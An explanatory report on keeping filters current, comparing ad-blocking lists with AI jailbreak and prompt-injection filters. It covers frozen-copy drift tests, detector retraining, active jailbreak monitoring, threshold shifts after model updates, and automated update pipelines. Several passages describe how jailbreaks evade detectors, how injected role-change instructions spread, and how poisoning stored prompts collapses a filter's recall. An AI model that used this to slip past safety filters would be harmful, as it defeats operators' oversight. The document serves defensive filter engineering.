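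Real users log in, click on things and visit obscure websites, so their data should be much better than a crawl's. Users give up some privacy, though, because AdGuard also receives the names of the websites where the rules matched. The volunteers also may not be typical users. For example, if nobody in Albania takes part, every rule for an Albanian site will look dead.

### Trimming a copy

A developer who needs a shorter list can trim a copy and leave the original unchanged. Chromium's *Generating a Smaller Filter List* describes how to collect about two months of requests from a public archive of web traffic, match them against the list, and keep the rules that match most often. *dns blocklists*, a collection of domain lists, offers a smaller version with only the domains that appear in rankings of the top million.

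An older version of Chromium's *Filter List Generation* instructions kept only the 1,000 most used rules but then put back every exception. This was sensible, judging by a test in which Snyder and colleagues found that a shortened list applied exceptions to only 2,508 requests, compared with 11,905 for the full list. The shortened list therefore blocked slightly more requests, and some of the extra ones were probably legitimate.

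Brave used a shortened "Slim List" on iPhones, where Apple limits the number of rules. The Mac Observer's *Brave Browser May Soon Drop Separate Ad Blocking List for iOS* reports that Brave's developers later considered replacing it with the list they use on other devices. Maintaining a trimmed copy takes extra work, so it makes sense only while the full list causes a real problem.

### Checking the common rules first

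Snyder and colleagues proposed a method that keeps every rule but doesn't make the user wait for all of them. The blocker works in two stages:

1. Before the browser sends a request, the blocker checks it against the small set of rules that often match. If one of them blocks the request, the browser does not send it.
2. If the request passes, the browser sends it, and the blocker checks the remaining rules in the background. When one of these matches, the blocker moves it into the small set, so it will stop the same request next time.

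The researchers built this into Adblock Plus and tested it on their 10,000 sites:

| Method | Median time per request | 90% of checks finish within | Requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full list before each request | 0.30 ms | 0.50 ms | 30,149 |
| Common rules only | 0.10 ms | 0.30 ms | 30,611 |
| Two stages: before the request | 0.20 ms | 0.30 ms | 31,446 |
| Two stages: in the background | 0.20 ms | 0.30 ms | 138 |
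| Two stages: total | 0.30 ms | 0.60 ms | 31,584 |

The background stage found 138 requests that the first stage had let through, so the first stage caught more than 99% of all the requests the two stages caught. The blocker started with 3,259 common rules and added 186 others during the test.

According to the paper, the method reduces the wait by 62.5%. The medians in the table fall by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20 milliseconds, so the 62.5% probably refers to averages, which a few slow checks can raise. The total work does not fall, because the blocker still checks the other rules later.

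The saving is also small in absolute terms. The paper gives an average of 0.21 milliseconds per request for the first stage, which implies about 0.56 for the full list. Each site in the test made about 75 requests, so the method would save roughly 26 milliseconds per site, too little for most people to notice. On a desktop computer, speed alone is therefore a weak reason to risk deleting a rule that still works.

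The first stage should include all the exceptions, as in Chromium's older instructions. The background stage checks only requests that the first stage allowed, so an exception stored there cannot undo a wrong block by the first stage.

An AI filter could divide its entries in the same way, but it should finish the second stage before releasing an answer, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. It could check the entries that match less often while the model is writing, which often takes several seconds, and show the answer only if none of them match.

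### When to keep an old AI entry

A few entries in AI lists become obsolete as clearly as a filter rule for an expired domain. If the bank's list contains "give me a tip for the 2022 World Cup final", nobody can still use the answer to place a bet. An entry for a command that worked only in a discontinued product is also obsolete.

Most jailbreak entries never reach that point, because a prompt that stops working on one model may still work on another. OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted most of the widely shared jailbreaks. If an editor had removed the entries for them, a company that later switched to a cheaper model, or one from another developer, could have needed them again.

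A lack of matches is also weaker evidence that an entry is dead when the list covers prompts rather than ads. People may have stopped using a prompt because the filter blocks it, and they could start again if the entry were deleted. An ad network has to pay to keep an abandoned domain, but anyone can keep an old prompt for free and try it again at any time.

Some requests are rare. If matches arrive independently at an average of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ). This is 5% when λ is about 3, so a year with no matches is consistent with an average of three a year. Missing three messages a year doesn't matter if they contain swear words, but it matters a great deal if they contain instructions that could help somebody kill a large number of people.

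Snyder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their measurements, which treat every blocked request as equally important. A rule that stops one very malicious file may be worth more than a rule that stops thousands of banners. They expected other security tools to handle the worst files, but an AI company may have no tool besides its list to catch the most dangerous requests.

An editor can compare the benefit of an entry with its cost. Let m be the number of harmful texts it is likely to stop in a year, h the harm that each would do, w the number of wrong blocks, c the harm of each wrong block, and k the yearly cost of running the entry. It is worth keeping if

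mh > wc + k

Nobody can measure h precisely, but the formula still helps to set priorities. An exact phrase that never matches blocks nothing by mistake and takes almost no computation to check, so there is little reason to delete it. A question that a language model has to answer for every message takes a noticeable amount of computation. An entry that still matches often, but only on harmless messages, is worse than a dead one and should be removed first, even though a count of matches would make it look like one of the most useful entries on the list.

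It's better to retire an entry by disabling it, as AdGuard's program can do with dead domains, than by deleting it. The software can then keep recording what the entry would have matched, and an editor can restore it if harmful requests return. Entries on the most serious subjects should stay active, because the model may already have answered a harmful request by the time the request appears in the record.

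The operator should also test retired entries against every new model before release, with the filter off. If each of Agent Threat Rules' 652 entries came with five example attacks, the whole set would be 3,260 prompts, which a program could run in an afternoon. If the new model gives a harmful answer to a retired entry's prompt, the operator should switch that entry back on.

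## Measuring staleness in AI filters and setting an update schedule

Testing retired entries against a new model shows whether an operator still needs them, but not how many new harmful texts the filter misses. To measure those misses, the operator needs recent texts that people have labelled independently of the filter.

### The frozen-copy test

The most direct way to find out how quickly a filter loses its value is to stop updating one copy of it:

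1. Save a copy of the filter with everything it depends on, including its thresholds and any embedding model.
2. At fixed intervals, such as once a month, collect new traffic and have people label it without seeing the filter's verdicts.
3. Run the frozen copy on these texts. If it gives scores, set the threshold so that it wrongly blocks a fixed share of the harmless texts, such as 0.1%.
4. Plot the share of harmful texts that it misses at that threshold.

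If the wrong-block rate isn't held fixed, a filter could appear to keep its recall by blocking more of everything. A pattern list has no threshold to adjust to hold that rate fixed, so its operator should plot misses and wrong blocks separately.

The operator should also run the current version on the same texts. If the frozen copy misses 5% and the current version misses 1%, the updates are lowering the miss rate by four percentage points. If both miss rates rise together, the editors are probably working on the wrong entries.

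The dates in the test data matter as much as the labels. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that results are invalid if a detector has trained on data from after the test period, and that a single snapshot of data can't show drift, however researchers divide it.

The wrong-block rate should be fixed at a low level because harmful texts are rare. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), only 7% of one detector's alarms were correct when one text in 1,000 was an attack.

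Choosing the threshold on the test texts makes the filter look better than it would in use, though, because a real service has to choose it in advance, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out. The operator should therefore also record how the copy performs with its original threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold may no longer give the intended wrong-block rate when ordinary traffic changes. In the week of a big horse race, for example, the bank's customers would probably ask more innocent questions about bets, and the filter would block more of them.

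Finding enough harmful texts takes the most work. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about three million requests to include 300 harmful ones. An operator can reduce this work by labelling everything that users reported or another filter flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. The operator must then weight each text in the random sample by the number of texts it represents.

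Labeling only the texts the filter was unsure about would be a mistake. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection, with thresholds fixed at a 1% rate of wrong blocks. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. On average, they gave the missed attacks about a 1% or lower probability of being attacks, so a reviewer who checked only borderline scores would have found very few of them.

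Even a test with 300 harmful texts gives only a rough estimate of how often the filter copy misses them. If it misses three, the measured rate is 1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%. With 30 misses in 3,000 texts, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues ran a frozen-copy test on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from WildChat. Because 1,200 of them had led a model to give toxic answers, the researchers checked those by hand and found 54 jailbreaks among them.

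About 900 of the jailbreaks were dated prompts from JailbreakHub. The other 3,000 were simulated. They came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, of which the Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, assuming that half the users were novices, who choose popular prompts, and half were experienced, who choose prompts that are gaining votes. The chance of drawing prompt i was

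P(i) = φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ)

For a novice, φᵢ is the prompt's upvotes minus its downvotes. For an experienced user, it is how fast that number is rising. Negative values count as zero.

Suppose three prompts have 50, 30 and 20 net votes and are gaining zero, one and four votes a day. A novice chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an experienced user with probabilities of 0%, 20% and 80%. If we average the two kinds of user, the third and newest prompt has a 50% chance of being chosen, although it has the fewest votes.

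The researchers added a different harmful question to each jailbreak that lacked one. They then trained a detector, a small language model, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a wrong-block rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

This is good evidence that the detector became less accurate, but the exact figure is uncertain. The simulated jailbreaks all come from 76 templates, each used about 40 times on average with different questions. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks a day and averaged their results over 28-day periods, so each period includes only 280. One or two popular templates that the detector failed to recognise could account for most of the 5.5%.

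### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The researchers also tried retraining the detector every week on all the data so far, using its own verdicts to label the new prompts. Over the whole period, recall at a 0.1% wrong-block rate rose from 95.8% to 99.7%. Retraining with human labels for every new prompt also gave 99.7%.

Training a detector on its own labels works when jailbreaks change slowly. If a new prompt shares most of its wording with an old one, the detector labels it as harmful and learns the new wording, which helps it recognise the next variation. But if the prompt uses an entirely new technique, the detector may label it as harmless and then train on that mistake.

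The detector also needs a good start. When the researchers gave it only one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, it could no longer reach a 0.1% wrong-block rate with its own labels. The table shows its recall at 0.3%:

| Retraining | Human labels | Own labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every week | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Every month | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

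Retraining the filter every two months achieved nothing when it used its own labels, but worked almost as well as weekly retraining when it used human labels. An operator with a limited budget may therefore gain more from carefully labelling some new texts than from retraining more often. The researchers labelled all the new texts, which no operator could do.

Retraining can even reduce a detector's recall. At a 1% wrong-block rate, the detector that started with one week of data had 98.0% recall without retraining and 97.5% when retrained weekly on its own labels. Another money-saving method, retraining the better-prepared detector only on the half of the data it classified with the least confidence, reduced its recall from 99.8% to 97.8%. This result and the confident misses that Biswas found suggest that borderline cases are a poor substitute for a full sample.

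### Testing what a suspect prompt does

To find new techniques, *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes a second method, active monitoring, which ignores how a prompt looks and tests whether it works as a jailbreak:

1. If the model's answer to a prompt seems harmful, another language model separates the harmful question from the text around it.
2. The software replaces the question with ten others, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model.
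3. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the software treats the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

A normal model refuses most of the ten questions, so five harmful answers suggest that the text around the questions overcame its training. A prompt that works for only one question usually fails this test, because the model either refuses the others or keeps answering the original one.

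At a 1% wrong-block rate, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It found a smaller share of all attempts, 81.5%, because it does not flag those that fail. The retrained detector did better on this data, with 99.8% recall at the same wrong-block rate. But active monitoring did not become less accurate over the ten months, and it was much better at recognising techniques that were absent from the data.

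The researchers tested this with two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. The retrained detector caught 10% of the successful prompts from one program and 14% from the other. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79%, respectively.

It is still unsuitable as the main filter because it has to wait for the model's answer and then needs up to ten more answers for each suspect prompt. It is probably best used to find examples for an editor, who can write an entry or add them to the training data.

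### Why the 5.5% may not apply elsewhere

The data are from 2023, and both models and jailbreaks have changed a great deal since. The researchers also considered only single messages with a reusable jailbreak. An attacker who spreads a request over a long conversation, or writes a jailbreak for one particular question, may be harder to catch.

The test also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so drift here means that popular prompts changed for reasons other than the detector, such as OpenAI's updates to its models. In a real service, people learn from each refusal, so a filter may lose accuracy sooner.

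Finally, the detector was a trained classifier, which can recognise a new prompt if the wording is similar enough to prompts it has seen. Fixed patterns mostly lack this ability, so the miss rate of a pattern list could change much more abruptly. Agent Threat Rules, for example, caught nearly all of one set of prompts and none of another. An operator should treat the 5.5% as an example result from a frozen-copy test and measure the rate for its own filter.

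### Calculating an update interval

The test result gives a first estimate of how often to update. Let m₀ be the miss rate of a new version, g the monthly increase and L the highest miss rate the operator will accept. If misses rise in a straight line, the version reaches the limit after

(L − m₀) / g

months. In *JailbreaksOverTime* the increase was 5.3 points in nine months, or 0.59 points a month. With a limit of 1%, that gives

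(1 − 0.2) / 0.59 = 1.36 months

or about six weeks. But the clock starts when the operator collects the last data for a version, and not when users receive it. If labelling, training, testing and delivery take two weeks, the version is already two weeks old on its first day of use:

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Age at which a version reaches it | Time between updates if each takes two weeks |
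| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 15 days | 1 day |
| 1% | 41 days | 27 days |
| 2% | 93 days | 79 days |

The operator would need to update roughly once a month to meet the 1% limit. Meeting the 0.5% limit would require a new version every day, so the only practical solution there is to prepare updates faster.

The straight line is doubtful. It would give an average miss rate of 2.85% over the nine months, but the researchers report an average of 4.2%, with a margin of error of two points. The higher figure suggests that misses rose quickly at first. If they had reached 5.5% after about four and a half months and then stayed there, the average would be 4.2%, and misses would have reached the 1% limit after three weeks instead of six.

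On the other hand, the line describes a detector trained on only one month of jailbreaks. Later versions learn from more data, so they may stay accurate longer. The detector that was retrained every two months with human labels missed only 0.4% of jailbreaks on average, although at the more lenient wrong-block rate of 0.3%.

Longer records from computer security also show uneven decline. *McNdroid* (2026) tested malware detectors trained on Android apps from 2013. They did much worse on apps from 2016 onwards than on those from 2014, but they did not always do worse on apps from 2018 to 2025 than on those from 2016 and 2017.

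*DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of domain names that malware generates automatically, a technique some ad networks also used. The detectors missed many more domains as the time between training and testing grew, and retraining them once a year helped only briefly.

An operator should therefore use the six-week estimate only to set its first schedule, and base later schedules on results from its own frozen copy. If the measured miss rate is already close to the limit halfway through the update interval, the interval is too long.

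### When a new technique appears

A sudden new technique can make any fixed schedule too slow. If it makes up a share s of all jailbreaks and the filter catches a share r of those, the overall miss rate becomes

(1 − s)m₀ + s(1 − r)

Suppose the filter normally misses 0.2% of jailbreaks but catches only 14% of those that use a new technique. The 14% is the better of the retrained detector's two results on automatically generated prompts. The overall miss rate passes 1% once the new technique accounts for about 1% of jailbreaks. If it accounts for 20%, the filter misses about 17% of all jailbreaks. The technique could spread that far within days if somebody posts a working prompt in a popular forum, and weekly retraining on the detector's own labels might not help.

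Most new techniques may be less of a problem. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a classifier's training data, then tested it on that type. It missed 0% to 8% of those jailbreaks, depending on the type, compared with 1.7% when the test contained only known types. The worst result was for prompts that make a moral argument, which resembled the other types least. At an 8% miss rate, a new type would have to make up more than 10% of jailbreaks before the ones missed amounted to 1% of all jailbreaks.

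The result is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy. Many of the type labels came from software that was only a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of the "unseen" type were probably in the training data. All the prompts were also written in ordinary English sentences, and most came from the same collection as JailbreakHub.

An operator needs a way to notice when an update can't wait. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes an alarm that looks for a run of prompts from an unfamiliar source, normally evaluating them in groups of 12. It still works, though less well, when the source changes more often than every 12 prompts. The tests do not cover an attacker who can watch the alarm and switch techniques to avoid it. On a busy service, the 12 prompts would be scattered among thousands of harmless ones, so the operator would probably have to pick out suspicious prompts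 before running the alarm.

Simpler signs of staleness are also useful, such as a sudden increase in user reports or a jailbreak that active monitoring finds but the main filter misses. Somebody needs the authority to release an update the same day a sign appears.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no newer published test that follows a frozen jailbreak filter through months of real traffic. The closest recent data concern prompt injection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected hidden instructions from web pages that an AI browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They classified each one by type of attack, position on the page and goal, and counted combinations that had not appeared in any earlier quarter:

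| Period | Different injections | New combinations | Injections per new combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 8 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 48 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 102 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 103 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 198 |

Nearly everything is new at the start of such a collection, so the early rows are of little use for measuring drift. In 2026, new combinations still appeared, but only about once in every 100 to 200 injections. Chen and colleagues argue that this growth does not come from collecting more injections, because the number collected each quarter rose and fell. But in 2026 the number of new combinations rose and fell with it.

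Changes in the mix of known attack types may matter more than new types. Attempts to give the agent a different role rose from 21.4% of injections at the end of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. A filter that was weak against this type would have missed a larger share of attacks, even if no new types had appeared.

These figures probably understate the number of new techniques. A page entered the collection only if a classifier or one of 25 regular expressions flagged it as suspicious, so any injection that none of them recognised would be missing. An operator that collects test texts with its own filter will also miss the injections its filter doesn't recognise.

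*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters, covering outputs as well as requests. The best caught between 93% and 96% of the harmful texts. But these results are from a single point in time, so they can't show drift.

Customers of a hosted filter can't freeze a copy of the filter, but a fixed set of texts like this one is still useful to them. By running the same texts through the filter regularly, they can detect changes that the vendor hasn't announced, but they can't tell whether the filter is keeping up with new attacks.

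This set is weaker for testing output filters, though, because one open model wrote all the answers and another, from 2023, reworded them. New models may phrase harmful answers differently, so a filter could do well on this set and still miss theirs.

### When the model changes

Outputs may suddenly become harder to recognise, because a developer's update can change a model's style overnight. The WildChat data from Creo and colleagues fit this pattern. Toxic replies fell after OpenAI's June 2023 update, with a Cliff's delta of −0.217, whereas in most other months delta was between −0.052 and 0.052. Another update could increase toxic replies instead.

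The frozen-copy test should therefore include samples from just before and just after every model update, and the operator should check output entries on the day of the release.

Updating a model can also change the error rates of a filter that reads the model's internal activity, as the first stage of Anthropic's newer system does. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained small classifiers of this kind, fixed their thresholds at a 1% wrong-block rate and then replaced the underlying model. The wrong-block rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, the wrong-block rate fell almost to zero, but recall dropped from 74% to 37%.

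An operator who looked only at AUC, which measures how well scores separate two groups, would have noticed nothing, because AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

Most of the large changes occurred when Shire and Kim replaced a raw model with a version trained to follow instructions, which is a bigger step than a typical update. Of the eight cases where both versions already had this training, the wrong-block rate more than doubled in one and fell by more than half in another.

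The repair takes little work. The operator runs about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold so that the filter again blocks 1% of them. In the nine cases of the study's first phase, this brought the average wrong-block rate back to between 0.96% and 1.02%, without any new labels.

The stored prompts then need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them and a 1% target, the threshold is at about the tenth-highest score. If an attacker added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the repair would raise the threshold to about their level. When Shire and Kim tried this, the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts afterwards.

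## Automating the updates

A program can reset a filter's threshold in a few minutes, but that can't make the filter recognize a new kind of threat. Someone has to write a new entry or retrain the filter. Researchers have tried to automate this work for ad blocking since at least 2014, and one company now automates most of it for an AI filter.

### Writing ad rules by trial and error

To write a rule for one website, an EasyList editor picks a request the page sends, blocks it, reloads the page, and checks that the ads are gone and everything else is still there. *AutoFR* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that repeats these steps without the editor.

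AutoFR starts with the broadest rule, which blocks a whole domain. It tries a subdomain or a path only if the broad rule removes ads but damages the page. To measure damage, it counts the visible images and pieces of text before and after. If the page loses a share i of its images and a share t of its text, the damage is

B = (i + t) / 2

The editor chooses how much of the page must remain, which was 90% in the main tests. A rule that keeps at least that much is scored by the share of ads it removes. A rule that removes ads but keeps less of the page scores zero, and one that removes no ads scores −1.

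Suppose a page has four ads, 20 other images and 50 pieces of text. A rule that removes three ads and one image does 2.5% damage and scores 0.75. A rule that removes all four ads, ten images and ten pieces of text does 35% damage and scores zero, so AutoFR tries narrower versions of it.

Because the formula averages images and text, a rule can remove a fifth of a page's images and still meet the limit if all the text remains. AutoFR also doesn't click on anything, so it would not detect a broken "buy" button.

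Pages change from visit to visit, so one trial per rule is not enough. AutoFR chooses the next rule to try with a standard method for gamblers who face several slot machines and don't know which pays best. It picks the rule with the highest value of

average score + 1.4 × √(log N / n)

where N is the number of trials so far and n is the number for this rule. The second term is large for rules it has rarely tried, so a single unlucky visit doesn't eliminate a good one.

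Testing ten candidate rules takes about 1,000 trials, which would take 13 hours on a live website. AutoFR therefore records ten visits to the site, including which script loaded what, and runs the trials on the recordings. This takes between 1.6 and 9 minutes per site.

Le and colleagues ran AutoFR on the 5,000 most popular websites, and it produced 361 different rules for 933 of them. The table shows the share of ads blocked within the damage limit:

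| Test | AutoFR | EasyList |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites that AutoFR wrote the rules for, January 2022 | 86% | 87% |
| The same sites and rules, July 2022 | 78% | – |
| The next 5,000 sites, all AutoFR rules | 72% | 86% |
| The next 5,000 sites, only rules AutoFR wrote for at least three sites | 80% | 86% |

The first row is impressive for a program that had no access to EasyList. Le and colleagues describe the rules as long-lasting, because only 6% of the sites needed a new run after six months. But the share of ads blocked fell by eight percentage points, so the sites that changed may have been among those with the most ads.

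The last two rows show the main difficulty, which is that a rule that works on one site may be harmful on another. CloudFront, for example, delivers files for many companies. If a site uses it only for ads, AutoFR can safely block all of cloudfront.net there, but the same rule would break other websites if it were applied everywhere. EasyList instead has 15 rules for particular CloudFront addresses. Keeping only the rules that AutoFR wrote for several sites reduces the risk of breaking sites but can't eliminate it.

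### Rules for neglected regions

Brave's researchers (Sjösten and colleagues) had tried a different approach for Albania, Hungary and Sri Lanka. After their classifier found an ad image, their software traced how the image had reached the page. Often one script had loaded a second, which had inserted the image. The software then blocked the earliest script that seemed safe to block, because an advertiser's script addresses change less often than its image addresses.

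It considered a script safe if the script added content to no more than two parts of the page and did not load another script that added more. This test is crude but deliberately cautious. The result was 1,310 new rules, which caught 1,771 ad addresses that the existing lists had missed, an increase of 27%.

Le and colleagues found that 99% of the published rules included a path, so an advertiser could evade most of them by renaming a folder. They also say that the design ignored breakage, but that criticism seems unfair given the two-part test.

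The first version of the classifier, which looked only at the image, shows that an automated system can become much less accurate on newer pages. Of the items it flagged as ads, 95.5% were ads in the original test data, but only 48.8% were on pages collected two to six months later. The new sample contained fewer ads, which would have lowered the figure to about 86% even if the error rate had stayed the same. But the classifier also made more errors. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the legitimate items in the first sample and 25% in the second. The researchers then added information about how each image had loaded, which raised the figure to 92%, although the new version found only 75% of the ads.

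### Why people still edit the lists

Le and colleagues reported that no ad blocker had replaced its list with a trained model by 2023, and they asked people in the field why. Running a model on every page uses up much of the time that blocking ads saves. A model's accuracy may also collapse on new pages, as the image classifier's did, and nobody can trace its mistakes to a particular line. Many of these models also learned from EasyList, so they needed people to keep editing it.

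Programs that write ordinary rules avoid some of these objections, because an editor can read a rule and delete it. But the programs still make mistakes. Böttger and colleagues used software to derive 181 rules against disguised trackers from patterns in web addresses, and the rules also matched 3% of the other requests in the test. For a list with millions of users, somebody would have to check those matches before adding the rules.

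Brave now uses a language model in a related tool, *Cookiecrumbler*, which looks for the notices that ask visitors to accept cookies. As heise online's *Brave blocks cookie banners* explains, a program opens popular websites through servers in different countries and picks out parts of the page that could be a notice. The language model then checks them. Brave publishes the suggested rules on GitHub, and maintainers and volunteers confirm or correct each one before it goes live.

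This division of labour suits neglected regions, since the program can visit Thai or Albanian sites every day without waiting for a complaint. But the rules it suggests then have to wait for volunteers to check them. If the program suggests 500 rules a day and the volunteers can check 50, the list improves only as fast as they can work.

Rules for detecting malicious email provide some evidence of how well language models write list entries. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared human-written rules with those of an AI system called ADÉ. ADÉ's rules caught fewer malicious messages but raised far fewer false alarms, and they were about as easy to evade. The people had an advantage in this comparison because they wrote rules for a whole type of attack, while ADÉ saw a single email. ADÉ wrote more helpful comments, which matter to anyone who later has to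 repair the rules.

### Learning from one jailbreak

AI developers have a stronger reason to automate updates than the maintainers of ad-blocking lists do, because anyone can reword a prompt in seconds. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rapid Response* that a developer who can't stop every jailbreak in advance should at least stop each one from working for long.

Their method begins when somebody notices a jailbreak that worked. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on it, each with a different harmful goal, and the developer uses these and harmless prompts to update the filter. The developer can either have a language model write regular expressions and revise them until they match the jailbreaks but not the harmless prompts, or train the existing filter further.

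The researchers tested this on six families of jailbreak. With one example from each family, both methods reduced the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold. Further training worked better, reducing the success rate by 99.6% for attacks in the same form and by 93.6% for altered versions, where the regular expressions did much worse.

Most of the benefit came from the variations. When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variations per family. An editor who receives a single report can therefore block far more attacks by generating variations of the prompt than by entering it as an exact phrase.

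The test conditions favoured the method. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, whereas real attackers would see which prompts the new filter refused and adjust. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the training and the test used harmless prompts from the same collection, WildChat. The method also needs somebody to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues say it may not be enough where a single answer could cause great harm.

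Peng worked at Anthropic, but the experiments used models and a filter from other companies, so they reveal little about how Anthropic updates its own classifiers. The company's papers on constitutional classifiers compare two designs, not the routine updates made in response to individual jailbreaks. The most detailed figures on routine updates come from a Chinese security company.

### How Sangfor updates its filter

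Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the system that Sangfor Technologies has used since April 2026 to update a filter for companies' chatbots. The filter is a small language model that labels each exchange harmful or harmless and gives a reason. When a new threat gets through, the system works as follows:

1. **Confirmation (about two hours of human work).** Security staff confirm the problem, describe it and supply at least 30 examples.
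2. **Writing examples (about five hours).** Several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, normally in both Chinese and English.
3. **Checking and selection (about three hours).** Software checks the examples, sends bad ones back for rewriting and selects those most useful to the current filter.
4. **Training and testing (about six hours).** The company trains a new filter and compares it with the old one.

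That makes 16 hours. If the result is close but not good enough, a further round of training adds about eight.

The content of the examples depends on the threat. For a new jailbreak, the software works out how the disguise changes a text and applies the same changes to ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, so the filter can't succeed by blocking everything in that style. For a new harmful subject, every harmless example concerns the same subject. When a bank noticed that the filter was letting through requests for help with gambling, the harmless examples had to include messages that discourage gambling, which a list of gambling words would block by mistake.

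To select examples, the software runs the current filter on each one eight times. It labels an example hard if the filter gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. It keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones so the new filter doesn't overcorrect. It adds one easy example for every two hard ones on the side where the filter already does well, and one for every four on the weaker side.

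The published totals imply that the gambling update used about 1,900 harmful and 840 harmless examples. Before the update, the filter had caught only 43% of the harmful messages, so most of its hard examples were harmful. The updated filter caught 98.9% of the harmful messages in the test and wrongly blocked 1.5% of the harmless ones.

The selection saves work more than it improves accuracy. Ming and colleagues report F1, which combines recall r with b, the share of blocks that are right:

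F1 = 2br / (b + r)

For gambling, the selected examples gave an F1 of 98.6%, compared with 97.3% for all 4,000 examples. For a jailbreak based on role play, the two results were almost identical. But using only the hard examples lowered F1 by eight or nine points in both cases.

Before release, the new filter must reach an F1 of 95% on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier threat. If the filter scores below 90%, the software writes new examples. A person takes over after two failures.

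### How much time it saves

Sangfor had needed 40 to 90 hours per threat to update the filter by hand. Ming and colleagues say the new system takes roughly a fifth of that time, but the time ranges for the two methods are consistent with anything from 18% to 60%. Human effort fell further, to about two hours.

Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Sangfor's staff had previously handled three or four a month, so the monthly number roughly doubled. It did not rise further because the company now has to wait for new threats to appear and for each release to pass review.

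These times start when somebody confirms the threat. EasyList's average correction times of two to six days start when a user reports the problem, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Neither includes the days or weeks before anyone noticed the problem.

The one failure was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. Volunteer lists are also weak in these languages, though for a different reason, so automation will probably help Albanian speakers less than Chinese speakers unless somebody supplies good examples.

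The table compares F1 on the six threats that the paper describes in detail. The second column gives the highest score among eight publicly available filters that nobody updated:

| Threat | Best of eight fixed filters | Sangfor before updates | Sangfor after six updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in classical Chinese | 93.4% | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about national territory | 27.1% | 21.6% | 99.1% |
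| False claims that could cause injury | 88.8% | 61.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 84.2% | 52.4% | 98.2% |
| Role play | 86.6% | 84.1% | 97.9% |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 78.4% | 58.0% | 97.0% |

Sangfor's filter should do best in this comparison because it is the only one trained on these threats. The row about territory is especially unfair, because a filter made for another country may have no rule against political claims that a Chinese customer has to block. Letting those claims through isn't a failure by the standards that filter was built to meet.

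A better test uses other researchers' published versions of the three jailbreaks. Sangfor's filter did much better than the others on classical Chinese, with 94.0% against 79.4%. On the other two, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models did about as well without any update, scoring 97.8% against Sangfor's 97.1% on role play and 91.4% against 92.4% on mathematical symbols. Sangfor's updates mainly fixed weaknesses in its own filter, which is still what an operator needs.

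### Updating without a person

Sangfor could save the remaining two hours by letting software decide what counts as a threat. Two other systems do this.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that looks for prompts unlike its training data and learns from each one it finds. In simulated waves of ten kinds of jailbreak, the filter usually reached its best result after two updates, while Meta's LlamaGuard usually needed four. The slowest case took 38 updates.

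However, every prompt in those updates was a jailbreak. On a real service, many unusual prompts are harmless, such as a question in Zulu or a page of code. The test would not have shown whether the filter had learned to block those too.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to a filter list. It keeps collections of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack methods and typical harmful answers. Every week or month, it searches the web for new datasets and research papers and adds what it finds. When a harmful prompt gets past the first check but the system catches the answer, it also adds that prompt to the collection.

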